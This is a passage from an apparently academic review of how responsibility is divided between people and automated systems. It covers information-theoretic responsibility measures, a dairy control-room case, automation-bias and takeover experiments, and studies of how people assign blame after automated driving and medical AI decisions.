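The predicted and measured scores have a correlation of 0.98, but this overstates the model's accuracy. The correlation is based on only six group averages, with each participant contributing to two of them. It also shows only that the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The predictions range from 0.12 to 0.87, while the measurements range only from 0.43 to 0.85. The model is good at predicting which arrangement will leave people with more influence, but it can be badly wrong about the amount.

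The largest errors came from participants who were weak classifiers and had a superior machine. They should have followed it almost all the time but relied on it far too little. With the machine's help they reached a d′ of 2.0, while the machine alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the colour of the square. Douer and Meyer conclude that these participants overestimated their own ability. The same thing happened in the second experiment, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

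The problem raised by the coin-tossing worker also appears in real data. The weak classifiers' causal responsibility was higher than the model's recommended level because they made avoidable mistakes. If an operating organisation or a regulator required a minimum score as proof that staff were properly involved, staff could reach it by doing their jobs worse.

The researchers also asked participants how much they had contributed. The group averages of their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured scores. But the ratings depended mostly on how good participants thought the machine was, and less on what they had done. In the laboratory, participants found out after every item whether they had been right. Many frontline operators rarely get such feedback, so their impressions may be less accurate.

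The laboratory paper misprints the formula, giving the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty about the machine for someone who knows the person's action. The 2018 paper correctly has H(X,Y) − H(Y). Both versions give the same answer in the example with alarms in half of all cases. For the machine that was set to miss almost nothing, the correct formula gives the published prediction of 0.73 from the experiment's settings, while the misprinted one gives about 0.48. The mistake therefore seems to be in the printed formula and not in the results.

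### A false alert in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model outside the laboratory, at an Israeli cheese factory, in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*. An operator and a shift supervisor run the factory's control room in 12-hour shifts, and 30 large containers hold the incoming milk. When a container is empty, a sensor sets off an alert, and the operator presses a button to flush the container with cleaning fluid.

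About once a month, a short circuit in one of the 30 sensors sets off this alert while there is still milk in the container. If the operator presses the button, detergent ruins the milk. Workers on the production line usually take about five minutes to notice that the product is coming out green. The average loss is 5,040 shekels. The operator can check first by walking to the container, climbing a ladder and looking under the lid. This takes 15 minutes, and if the container is empty, the delay costs the dairy 750 shekels.

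Each container runs out 4.8 times a day on average, and false alerts are so rare by comparison that an alert is correct 99.975 per cent of the time. The operators also have some idea of which containers are full, because they connect the delivery pipes themselves. They estimated that they would be right about a given container 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose there is an alert, but the operator thinks the container still has milk in it. There are two ways this can happen:

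- The alert is correct and the operator is wrong, with a probability of 0.99975 × 0.1 = 0.099975.
- The alert is false and the operator is right, with a probability of 0.00025 × 0.9 = 0.000225.

Even when the operator doubts the alert, the container is empty 99.78 per cent of the time. Checking it therefore costs about 748 shekels on average, while flushing it without a check costs about 11. The cheapest policy is to flush after every alert, whatever the operator thinks. An operator who follows this policy adds nothing to the sensor's output, so H(X|Y) and the operator's objective responsibility are both zero.

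The dairy has about 144 alerts a day. If operators checked every alert they doubted, they would make around 390 needless trips up the ladder each month, at a cost of nearly 300,000 shekels, to save at most one container of milk. This result depends little on how accurate the operators think they are, because they would have to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time before their doubts justified a check.

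Whether an operator should check a doubted alert depends on the stakes. The study does not give the point at which checking becomes worthwhile, but it can be calculated from the study's figures. A wrong flush would have to cost more than 444 times as much as a needless delay, or about 333,000 shekels, which is some 66 times the dairy's average loss. In a chemical plant where the wrong flush could injure someone, an operator with the same memory and the same sensor should check, and would then score above zero. The dairy operator's score of zero therefore depends on the price of milk as well as the quality of the sensor.

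### What the dairy's staff thought

The researchers described three incidents to five people at the dairy: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, the quality assurance manager, the chief financial officer and a production-line worker. For each incident, each person rated from 0 to 100 per cent how well the operator involved had acted and how responsible that operator was for the loss.

In the first story, the supervisor filled a container half an hour before the alert and is now busy elsewhere. The operator flushes the container at once, destroying 2,000 litres of milk worth 10,000 shekels. The operator who took part in the study thought this was mostly the right thing to do and assigned the operator in the story little responsibility, because the alerts are reliable and there are many every day. The supervisor who took part held the operator in the story fully responsible, and said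 that the operator could have called the supervisor back to ask. The two managers and the production-line worker gave similar ratings.

In the second story, the operator remembers that the container was full some hours ago, so the alert is plausible, and the flush destroys only 400 litres. The supervisor and the managers now assigned the operator only part of the responsibility. In the third, the operator suspects a false alert and checks, but the alert is correct, and the delay costs the dairy 750 shekels. Most of the five approved of the check, and the quality assurance manager assigned the operator little responsibility. But the supervisor, the financial officer and the production-line worker still held the operator responsible for the delay. The supervisor and the financial officer blamed the operator for a loss both when the operator trusted the alert and when the operator doubted it.

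Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. That is plausible, but each role had only one respondent, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal. They also cite the laboratory study as earlier evidence that people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves. But in the revised version of that study, participants rated another person's responsibility much as they rated their own. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) later compared the two points of view directly in an experiment with pairs of participants.

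The managers may also have been rating role responsibility, whereas the formula measures only causal responsibility. Flushing the right container is part of the operator's job, so a manager could reasonably call the operator responsible for a wrong flush. A rating of 100 per cent therefore does not necessarily contradict a score of zero, although it would be unfair to punish the operator on the basis of the rating alone.

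The supervisor's complaint is stronger than the study suggests. A full container lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is far more likely to be false than an average alert. The operator may not have known when the container was filled, but the supervisor did, and a call would probably have taken much less than 15 minutes. The model includes only two actions, flushing the container and climbing the ladder. It shows that always flushing is better than checking every doubted alert, but not that the operator did everything reasonable that morning.

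### Judging a single event

After an accident, investigators usually want to know about one decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. The bank's risk system had issued a warning, but nobody acted on it. The chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned. Whether that was fair depends partly on how many false warnings the system produced and what else the staff knew.

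Entropy is of no use here, because a single event has no distribution. Douer and Meyer propose two other measures for cases in which the person made the final choice. The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of how likely each possible situation was: one from the machine's information alone, one from the person's own observations alone, and one from both together. The share is

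D(both, machine) / [D(both, machine) + D(both, person)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to 1 for sets with nothing in common. The nearer the combined estimate is to what the machine alone would suggest, the smaller the person's share.

The second measure is how reasonable the person's action was. It is the mathematical constant e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected benefit, divided by e raised to the power of the best available action's expected benefit. The best action always scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0.

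In their worked example, one case in five is a signal and the machine is somewhat more accurate than the person. The machine reports a signal, but the person has seen strong evidence of noise. The probability of a signal is 72 per cent given the machine's report alone, 1 per cent given the person's evidence alone, and 8 per cent given both. The person rejects the case, but it turns out to be a signal, and the person loses 20 points. The person's share of the information is 79 per cent, but the decision was fully reasonable and scores 1. Rejecting a case like this is wrong 8 per cent of the time, even when nobody makes a mistake.

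Separating the two questions fixes much of what was wrong with the original score. A person who tosses a coin can no longer be rated as a good decision-maker, because the second measure compares the action with the evidence. It also excludes outcomes, so bad luck doesn't lower a person's score.

The second measure has a weakness, however, because its value depends on the units. In the dairy, checking a doubted alert costs 737 shekels more on average than flushing the container. Checking scores almost zero for reasonableness if the calculation is in shekels, but 0.48 if it is in thousands of shekels. The measure reliably identifies the best action, but its penalty for the second-best is arbitrary unless someone has first fitted the scale to how people really choose.

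Both measures also require investigators to reconstruct what the person saw and how much they cared about each outcome. For UBS, Douer and Meyer explain what information the calculation would need but do not carry it out.

### Decisions that unfold over time

The original model does not account for time, so it treats a pilot with 15 seconds to respond to an advisory the same as a doctor with a whole afternoon. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) replaces entropy with a measure of how strongly one thing causes another, and applies it to a decision whose conditions change as it unfolds.

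Saad and Meyer find that a machine has to be very accurate to influence people much, and that even an excellent machine is unlikely to change the mind of someone who is also good at the task. The machine has a major influence only at certain combinations of its ability and the person's. Near such a combination, a small loss of ability through tiredness can sharply reduce the person's causal responsibility, a drop they call a "Responsibility Cliff". A controller who contributes substantially at the start of a night shift may therefore do little more than pass on the machine's decisions by the end of it, even though their authority and duties have not changed.

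In an experiment in *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025), participants largely followed the rules for rational decisions, but they relied on the machine according to how accurate they thought it was, which sometimes differed from its actual accuracy. They mostly decided at the first stage, and having the machine typically made them slower. If frontline operators behave the same way, even good advice may have little effect when it arrives late.

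### The decisions behind the machine

The original formula needs conditions to stay the same, because it averages over many cases. Learning, tiredness and software updates can change how a person and a machine work together. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals to see whether it stabilizes. This may work for a sensor that fails once a month, but less well for Matthias's lifts, which keep learning as long as they run.

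Calculating the score also requires knowing the error rates. The dairy had records of its sensor faults but had to rely on the operators' own guess about how often they were right, though the guess hardly mattered there. For a new system that rarely fails, there may be too little data to estimate how often it does, which makes the frontline operator's score uncertain too.

The most serious omission is that ResQu does not assign the machine's share of responsibility to any person. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), which proposes a rival measure for people and machines that move around one another, points out that ResQu divides responsibility only between the human and the automation. A score of zero for the dairy's operator does not show whether the sensor's manufacturer, the engineer who connected it to the control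 system or the manager who bought it should answer for the spoiled milk.

If the dairy's operators flush after every alert, the factory loses about one container a month, or around 60,000 shekels a year. That loss may be reasonable, but management accepts it when it keeps the sensors as they are. A second sensor, or a timer showing when each container was last filled, might catch most false alerts. The model treats the equipment as fixed, so it cannot be used to assess whether to change it.

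*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) starts from choices of this kind and treats an action as a change to how a system makes decisions. To work out how far someone is to blame for the change, it compares the change with an alternative and discounts the blame according to the expected cost of making decisions under each. On this approach, a manager who kept a faulty sensor because the alternative was ruinously expensive would have a better excuse than one who could have fixed the problem with a cheap timer.

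## Experiments on supervising and taking over from automation

A formula for causal responsibility can show how much an attentive person would add to a machine's decisions, but experiments are needed to show whether people stay attentive and whether they can take over when the machine fails. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers were giving frontline operators a job nobody could do properly. The paper deals mainly with process plants such as chemical works, but its argument applies to any job in which a person watches a machine that rarely fails.

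### What automation leaves for people to do

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Bainbridge found this ironic for two reasons. The company installs the machine because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. The operator also has to take over after a long time without practice, when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

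An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring automation may control the plant like a novice. An operator who takes over after a fault then has trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for using that knowledge.

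Operators also need to know what the plant is doing, and researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

Bainbridge made an argument and cited earlier studies to support it. The studies of manual skill compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, so they show how much skill there is to lose but not how quickly operators lose it. Measuring that would require testing the same operators repeatedly over months or years.

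### Relying on an aid that sometimes fails

Bainbridge, citing 1950 research on vigilance, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People who have an automated aid can start missing things much sooner. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students completed eight simulated flights, each lasting 8 minutes 20 seconds. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or a gauge entered a red zone.

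Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
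| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 wrong instructions followed | Not applicable |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of using a machine's cues instead of looking for information oneself. A closely related term, complacency, means monitoring a machine less because it has worked well so far.

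Tiredness cannot explain the difference between the groups, because both watched the same gauges for the same length of time. Excessive trust is not a good explanation either, because the students who had the aid relied on it heavily even though they underrated it. They thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They also found the work no easier than the other group did, so the aid did not obviously leave them with more attention to spare.

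The aid still helped overall, and its benefit may have been larger than the totals suggest. The unaided students' score adds up only if they got all six wrong-instruction events right, so it may include those points automatically.

Experience doesn't prevent automation bias. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists significantly less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. A second person may not help either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events as before, probably because they had no instruction to prompt them to check.

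### Whether accountability makes people check

Experiments have had mixed results on whether staff check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. In two studies by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the aids were more likely to check them and made fewer errors. But the comparison is between people who happened to differ in how accountable they felt, and a conscientious pilot may both feel more accountable and check more.

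A better test is to hold some people accountable and not others. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues did this with pilots of highly computerised aircraft, it made no significant difference to their performance. It had more effect in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

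*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka and two colleagues, in which participants who were made accountable missed fewer events and followed fewer instructions that they should have ignored. Wilkins found few other studies of this kind, and most experiments on accountability were short, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

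Airline pilots may already feel so accountable that a reminder from a researcher adds little. If so, threatening professional staff with blame is unlikely to improve their supervision much. Accountability can only work by making people use the time and information they have. The students could see accurate gauges and had ten seconds to respond to each one, whereas a controller whose conflict alert comes too late doesn't have enough time to respond.

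### Recovering after a breakdown

The students in Skitka's experiment had to make up for an aid's occasional mistakes, but when automation stops altogether, the operator has to do the whole task by hand. A 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss in their critique of research on levels of automation, combined 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A machine counted as more automated if it did more of a given function or also took over a later one, such as choosing the action as well as analysing the situation.

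For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. In the 16 experiments that measured performance while the automation was working, the average was +0.51, so more automation generally went with better results. In the nine that measured how well people did the task by hand after a breakdown, the average was −0.34.

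The pattern was much stronger in experiments that compared a machine that only provides information with one that also selects the action. In these experiments, the averages were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. This may be because choosing an action forces people to keep track of what is going on. In air traffic control, the short-term conflict alert only provides information and leaves the controller to find a solution, while software that proposes new routes also selects the action. On this evidence, controllers should find it harder to cope with losing the route software than with losing the alert.

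Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that people had less of it with more automation, four found no difference and two found that people had more.

These numbers, such as the tau of −0.34, show the direction of the effect but not how many extra seconds or errors a breakdown would cause. The figure of −0.90 comes from no more than six experiments, and the participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. One of the few experiments with professionals, by Metzger and Parasuraman in 2005, tested air traffic controllers and found that the degree of automation did not affect any of the measures.

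Jamieson and Skraaning object more fundamentally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts, so results from simple tasks will not show how people will perform in a real control room. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from that. Their argument is a good reason not to choose a power station's level of automation from a table of student results, but a weaker reason to ignore the warning about breakdowns, which matches what Bainbridge had concluded from real plants.

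### Taking back control of a car

Drivers of partly automated cars face the same problem with far less time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review from 2026, reports that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to resume control in 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, and 2.72 seconds in 520 cases from the research literature. The averages of individual studies in the literature ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The manufacturers' cases may well involve test drivers, whose job is to watch for trouble.

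The review finds no agreement on a takeover time that applies to every situation. The time depends on the driver's age, what the driver was doing, how urgent the situation is, how heavy the traffic is, and whether the car requests the takeover with a sound, a light or a vibration. A designer who allows only the time an average driver needs in an average situation will leave many drivers with too little.

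Researchers have usually given drivers several seconds' warning before they had to take over. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* (2025) lists earlier experiments with warnings of 5 to 8 seconds and used 7 seconds in its own. Real cars can give much less. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), researchers drove two cars into situations that their steering systems could not handle. One car asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.

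At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 16 metres in 0.56 seconds and about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds. A driver who waited for the request and then reacted in the average time would already be well outside the lane. The manufacturer can reply that the driver should have been watching the road and that the request is only a backup. Safety then depends on the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up. Uber expected its safety drivers in Arizona to spot failures unaided, without even the half-second of warning.

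Reaction times also leave out part of the task. They usually run from the takeover request until the driver starts to take control. A driver can grab the wheel before knowing what is in the next lane, so a fast takeover is not necessarily safe.

Studies disagree about whether partial automation makes drivers disengage. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found that it left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more, and others did not.

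### When there are more decisions than time to check them

In these experiments, one person supervised one machine, but someone who reviews the output of AI systems may have to approve far more decisions than anyone could examine. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, analyse this problem in software development, where AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests check them and a person approves each one. They define a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision goes ahead even though nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity means being able to work out, in the time available, what the decision does and how it could go wrong.

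As the number of decisions needing approval in a shift grows beyond what a reviewer can properly check, the reviewer has less time to understand each one. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once the number exceeds the reviewer's capacity by a certain factor, which they call τ, checking no longer affects the result. The reviewer sees that the automated tests have passed and signs. The approval looks the same in the records as one that followed a careful examination.

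Suppose a reviewer has to approve 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. Without any breaks, that leaves about 29 seconds for each decision. If a proper check takes five minutes, even a reviewer with no automation bias could properly check only 96 decisions (H = 96), fewer than one in ten of those that need approval (G = 1,000). Under the consistency rule, the reviewer has authority over all 1,000 decisions but the ability to handle only 96.

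Companies often respond to failures by adding more automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar think this makes the vacuum worse, because busy reviewers will look at the test results instead of the code and gradually stop understanding how the code works. They see three ways out, each with a drawback.

- **Slow down.** The company limits the number of decisions to what its reviewers can check, and gives up much of the speed that it wanted from automation. In the example, it would have to cut the number to 96 or employ 11 reviewers.
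- **Make someone responsible for the whole batch.** That person answers for how well the system works overall, and does not have to approve each decision.
- **Let the system decide.** The organisation accepts liability for whatever happens. Romanchuk and Bondar admit that this makes the vacuum official without filling it.

Under the second option, the person in charge properly checks a random sample of 96 of the 1,000 decisions. If 10 of the 1,000 are faulty, there is about a 64 per cent chance that the sample will include at least one of them, which would be a sign that something is wrong with the system. On average, though, the sample will include only about one of the ten, and the other nine will go through. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to supervise a system whose mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo, but a poor way to stop a single disastrous mistake.

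*The Responsibility Vacuum* is a theoretical argument, and Romanchuk and Bondar did not measure τ in any workplace. They reply that they do not need to, because some number of decisions must exceed any fixed capacity. That is true, but a manager can't learn from it whether the limit is 100 decisions a day or 1,000. They also claim that checking collapses suddenly at the limit, but their reasoning doesn't rule out a gradual decline. And a sensible reviewer would skim the routine decisions and spend most of the shift on the riskiest, rather than give each one 29 seconds. The argument is strongest when nobody can tell in advance which decisions are risky. Romanchuk and Bondar also restrict it to decisions that are irreversible or expensive to get wrong, such as payments.

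Research on the operation of computer networks shows how little is known about such reviewers. According to *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026), systems based on language models have become better at collecting evidence and drafting changes, but they still lack the authority to make the changes, so it matters a great deal how well people review the drafts. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, surveyed research on AI agents in this field up to August 2026. They found fairly strong evidence that the agents can help to diagnose faults, much less evidence about letting them change anything, and no study whose main purpose was long-term observation of the people who work with them.

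Existing studies of users tend to measure whether people find an automated system helpful. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), 105 engineers used a chatbot while they built and ran a large demonstration network, and 68.1 per cent of their ratings were positive. The ratings don't show whether the engineers would have noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

### Designs that make supervision easier

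Bainbridge suggested remedies that depend on how much time the operator has. If a plant is cheap and simple to shut down, it should shut down automatically. If a failure develops over several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response to such a failure exists and the failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

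Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted machines to monitor for unusual corrections and to fail obviously. Operators could keep up their skills by running the plant by hand briefly each shift or by practising on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so the training should teach general problem-solving strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice during normal work.

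Some obvious remedies can backfire. Adding artificial failures to keep people alert would teach them to distrust the machine. Asking people to check everything also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Ahmed, Anni and Rony warn in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) that detailed explanations of a machine's advice can overload busy staff and make them more likely to accept the advice. They base this on a review of other research and have not tested their own model of how such failures spread.

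A person and a machine can still do better together than either would alone, especially if the person has information that the machine lacks. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid did only slightly better than the aid by itself, averaging 88.67 correct responses compared with its 88. Students without the aid averaged 83.68. A student who checked the gauges at every announcement, and kept checking them when there was no announcement, could have scored close to 100. People can do both, but the aid made them less likely to.

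### From short experiments to years of work

It is hard to know how far these numbers apply outside the laboratory. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) points out that drivers in a simulator do not feel the forces of a moving car and know they cannot be hurt, which probably changes how they behave. In some experiments, a hidden person plays the part of the automation and cannot exactly copy the timing of a real system.

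Failures are also far more common in experiments than at work. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events in little more than an hour, and the students had been told to expect failures. At the Israeli dairy, about one alert in 4,000 was false. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a machine effectively once it had worked well for a long time, so the students may have been more watchful than staff who last saw a failure a month ago. But staff have more training than students and more to lose, and they may notice a problem by its smell or noise.

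Short experiments are least informative about skill. In 1983, many of the people supervising automated plants had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on skills that later generations would not have. An experiment can test students, who never had those skills, or veteran pilots, who learned them before the automation arrived, but neither group can show how well a career supervisor would take over after twenty years of monitoring.

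## Experiments on whom people blame

People who supervise automation often have little chance of correcting its mistakes. Under the consistency rule, this should reduce how much they have to answer for. Researchers have tested whether people do blame these supervisors less, usually by asking participants to read a short invented story, called a vignette, and rate how much each party is to blame.

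### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), by Awad, Levine and six colleagues, describes cars with two drivers. The primary driver drives, while the secondary driver watches and should step in if the primary makes a mistake. Either can be a person or a machine. With Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the machine drives and the person watches, while Toyota's Guardian system reverses the roles.

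Participants read about two kinds of crash that killed a pedestrian. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course until the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver is heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. Participants then rated both drivers on 100-point scales.

After a bad intervention, participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. In the first study, that driver's blame score was 64 points higher than the other's, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. After a missed intervention, when both had made a mistake, participants blamed the person more than the machine. The size of this difference varied greatly between the five studies.

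| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the person (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short vignettes | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short vignettes | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Vignettes in which the car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The last two studies used the same kind of article, so the fall from 10.7 to 2.6 points probably comes from differences in who took part. In the national sample, the average ratings for person and machine were all between about 65 and 70. People seem to blame the person more, but among Americans as a whole the difference is tiny.

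The first study also found that participants blamed a machine driver less when its supervisor was a person rather than another machine. When machines filled both roles, each scored 68 for blame. A machine that drove in exactly the same way scored 57 if a person was supposed to be watching it. Having a human supervisor therefore gave the machine's maker some protection, at least among these online participants.

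Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers after crashes of this kind, and suggest that national law should set safety standards instead. They note that until the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people inside their cars because everyone blamed the drivers. This history is a reasonable argument for regulation, but a difference of 2.6 points is weak evidence that juries will be biased.

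In 2021, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations they tested. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that the result depends on the comparison. Franklin and colleagues compared an automated car with a person driving an ordinary one, while Awad and Levine compared two drivers who share a car. The two findings are compatible, though they seem opposed. Someone can think that a self-driving car deserves more blame than a human driver for the same mistake, and that a supervisor who lets the car make that mistake deserves even more.

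### Blame for drivers who could not have prevented the crash

Drivers who fail to intervene may have had no real chance to do so. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether this affects blame. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five vignettes about a partly automated car that has driven itself for a long time without trouble. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it asks the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

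Robyn is watching the road in one version and distracted in the other four, either by choosing to use the car's entertainment system or by starting to daydream. Participants rated how aware Robyn was, how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the crash.

Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to take over, but their ratings of Robyn's ability had almost no relation to their ratings of Robyn's responsibility. In the researchers' statistical model, Robyn's responsibility score was 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. Participants blamed Robyn more when Robyn was distracted, and it made no difference whether Robyn had chosen to read the news or drifted into a daydream. They did not shift any blame to the manufacturer when Robyn was less able to act.

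Many participants explained that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and should have known from the manual that it needed supervision. This is a fair point about a driver who decides to read the news and is to blame much as a drunk driver is. It is much less convincing for daydreaming, because people don't choose to daydream and long periods of watching a machine encourage it. It doesn't apply to the version in which Robyn was watching the road.

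The participants therefore did not follow the consistency rule, but they may not have known the reason for it. Beckers and colleagues did not tell them how badly people supervise automation, and 201 of the original 250 had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. The few who mentioned slow reactions or wandering attention held Robyn less responsible. A jury that heard an expert explain the research might do the same, though nobody can tell from this experiment.

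The published summary of the vignettes is also flawed because it describes both the long and the short daydream as lasting "a few seconds". If participants saw this wording, they had little reason to judge the two differently.

Robyn's 56-point lead over the manufacturer is much larger than the 2.6-point gap in the American national sample. One possible reason is that Robyn's car requested help, so participants may have thought it had worked as it should. The cars in Awad and Levine's missed interventions failed to avoid the pedestrian.

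### The person at the controls and the person watching

Participants in these experiments judged a driver they had only read about. In a 2020 experiment, Douer and Meyer put participants in pairs, and one member of each pair made decisions with the help of an automated system while the other watched. Both gave broadly similar ratings of how much the decision-maker had contributed. But decision-makers tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system rather than to their own limitations, while observers took too little account of how good the system was.

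This second error is more dangerous for frontline operators. An observer who underestimates a machine will think the operator should have overruled it, even when following it was the right decision. The managers at the Israeli dairy may have made the same mistake when they blamed an operator for trusting a very reliable alert. Seeing the machine at work does not necessarily prevent this error, since the observers in the experiment made it after watching the whole task.

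### Doctors who overrule a program

Unlike Robyn, a doctor advised by a program usually has time to disagree with it. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law, which favours standard care, would discourage doctors from following unusual advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses.

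In the vignette, a hospital routinely uses an approved AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends that a woman with ovarian cancer receive either the standard dose or one five times as large. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Each participant read one of the four combinations and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

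Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They analysed responses from 2,808 people: 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries have to choose between experts hired by each side.

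| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The article misprints one of the German doctors' averages as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The other statistics show it should be about 6.07.

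All the groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. For non-standard advice, Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judged accepting and rejecting alike, meaning that the ratings differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points among the American adults. This margin is generous, since it would also cover the 0.71-point difference in the Americans' ratings for standard advice, which is clearly not zero. But their ratings for non-standard advice differed by only 0.13 points, so "alike" is fair for them. It is less certain for the German doctors, whose ratings differed by 0.28 points and who were a much smaller group.

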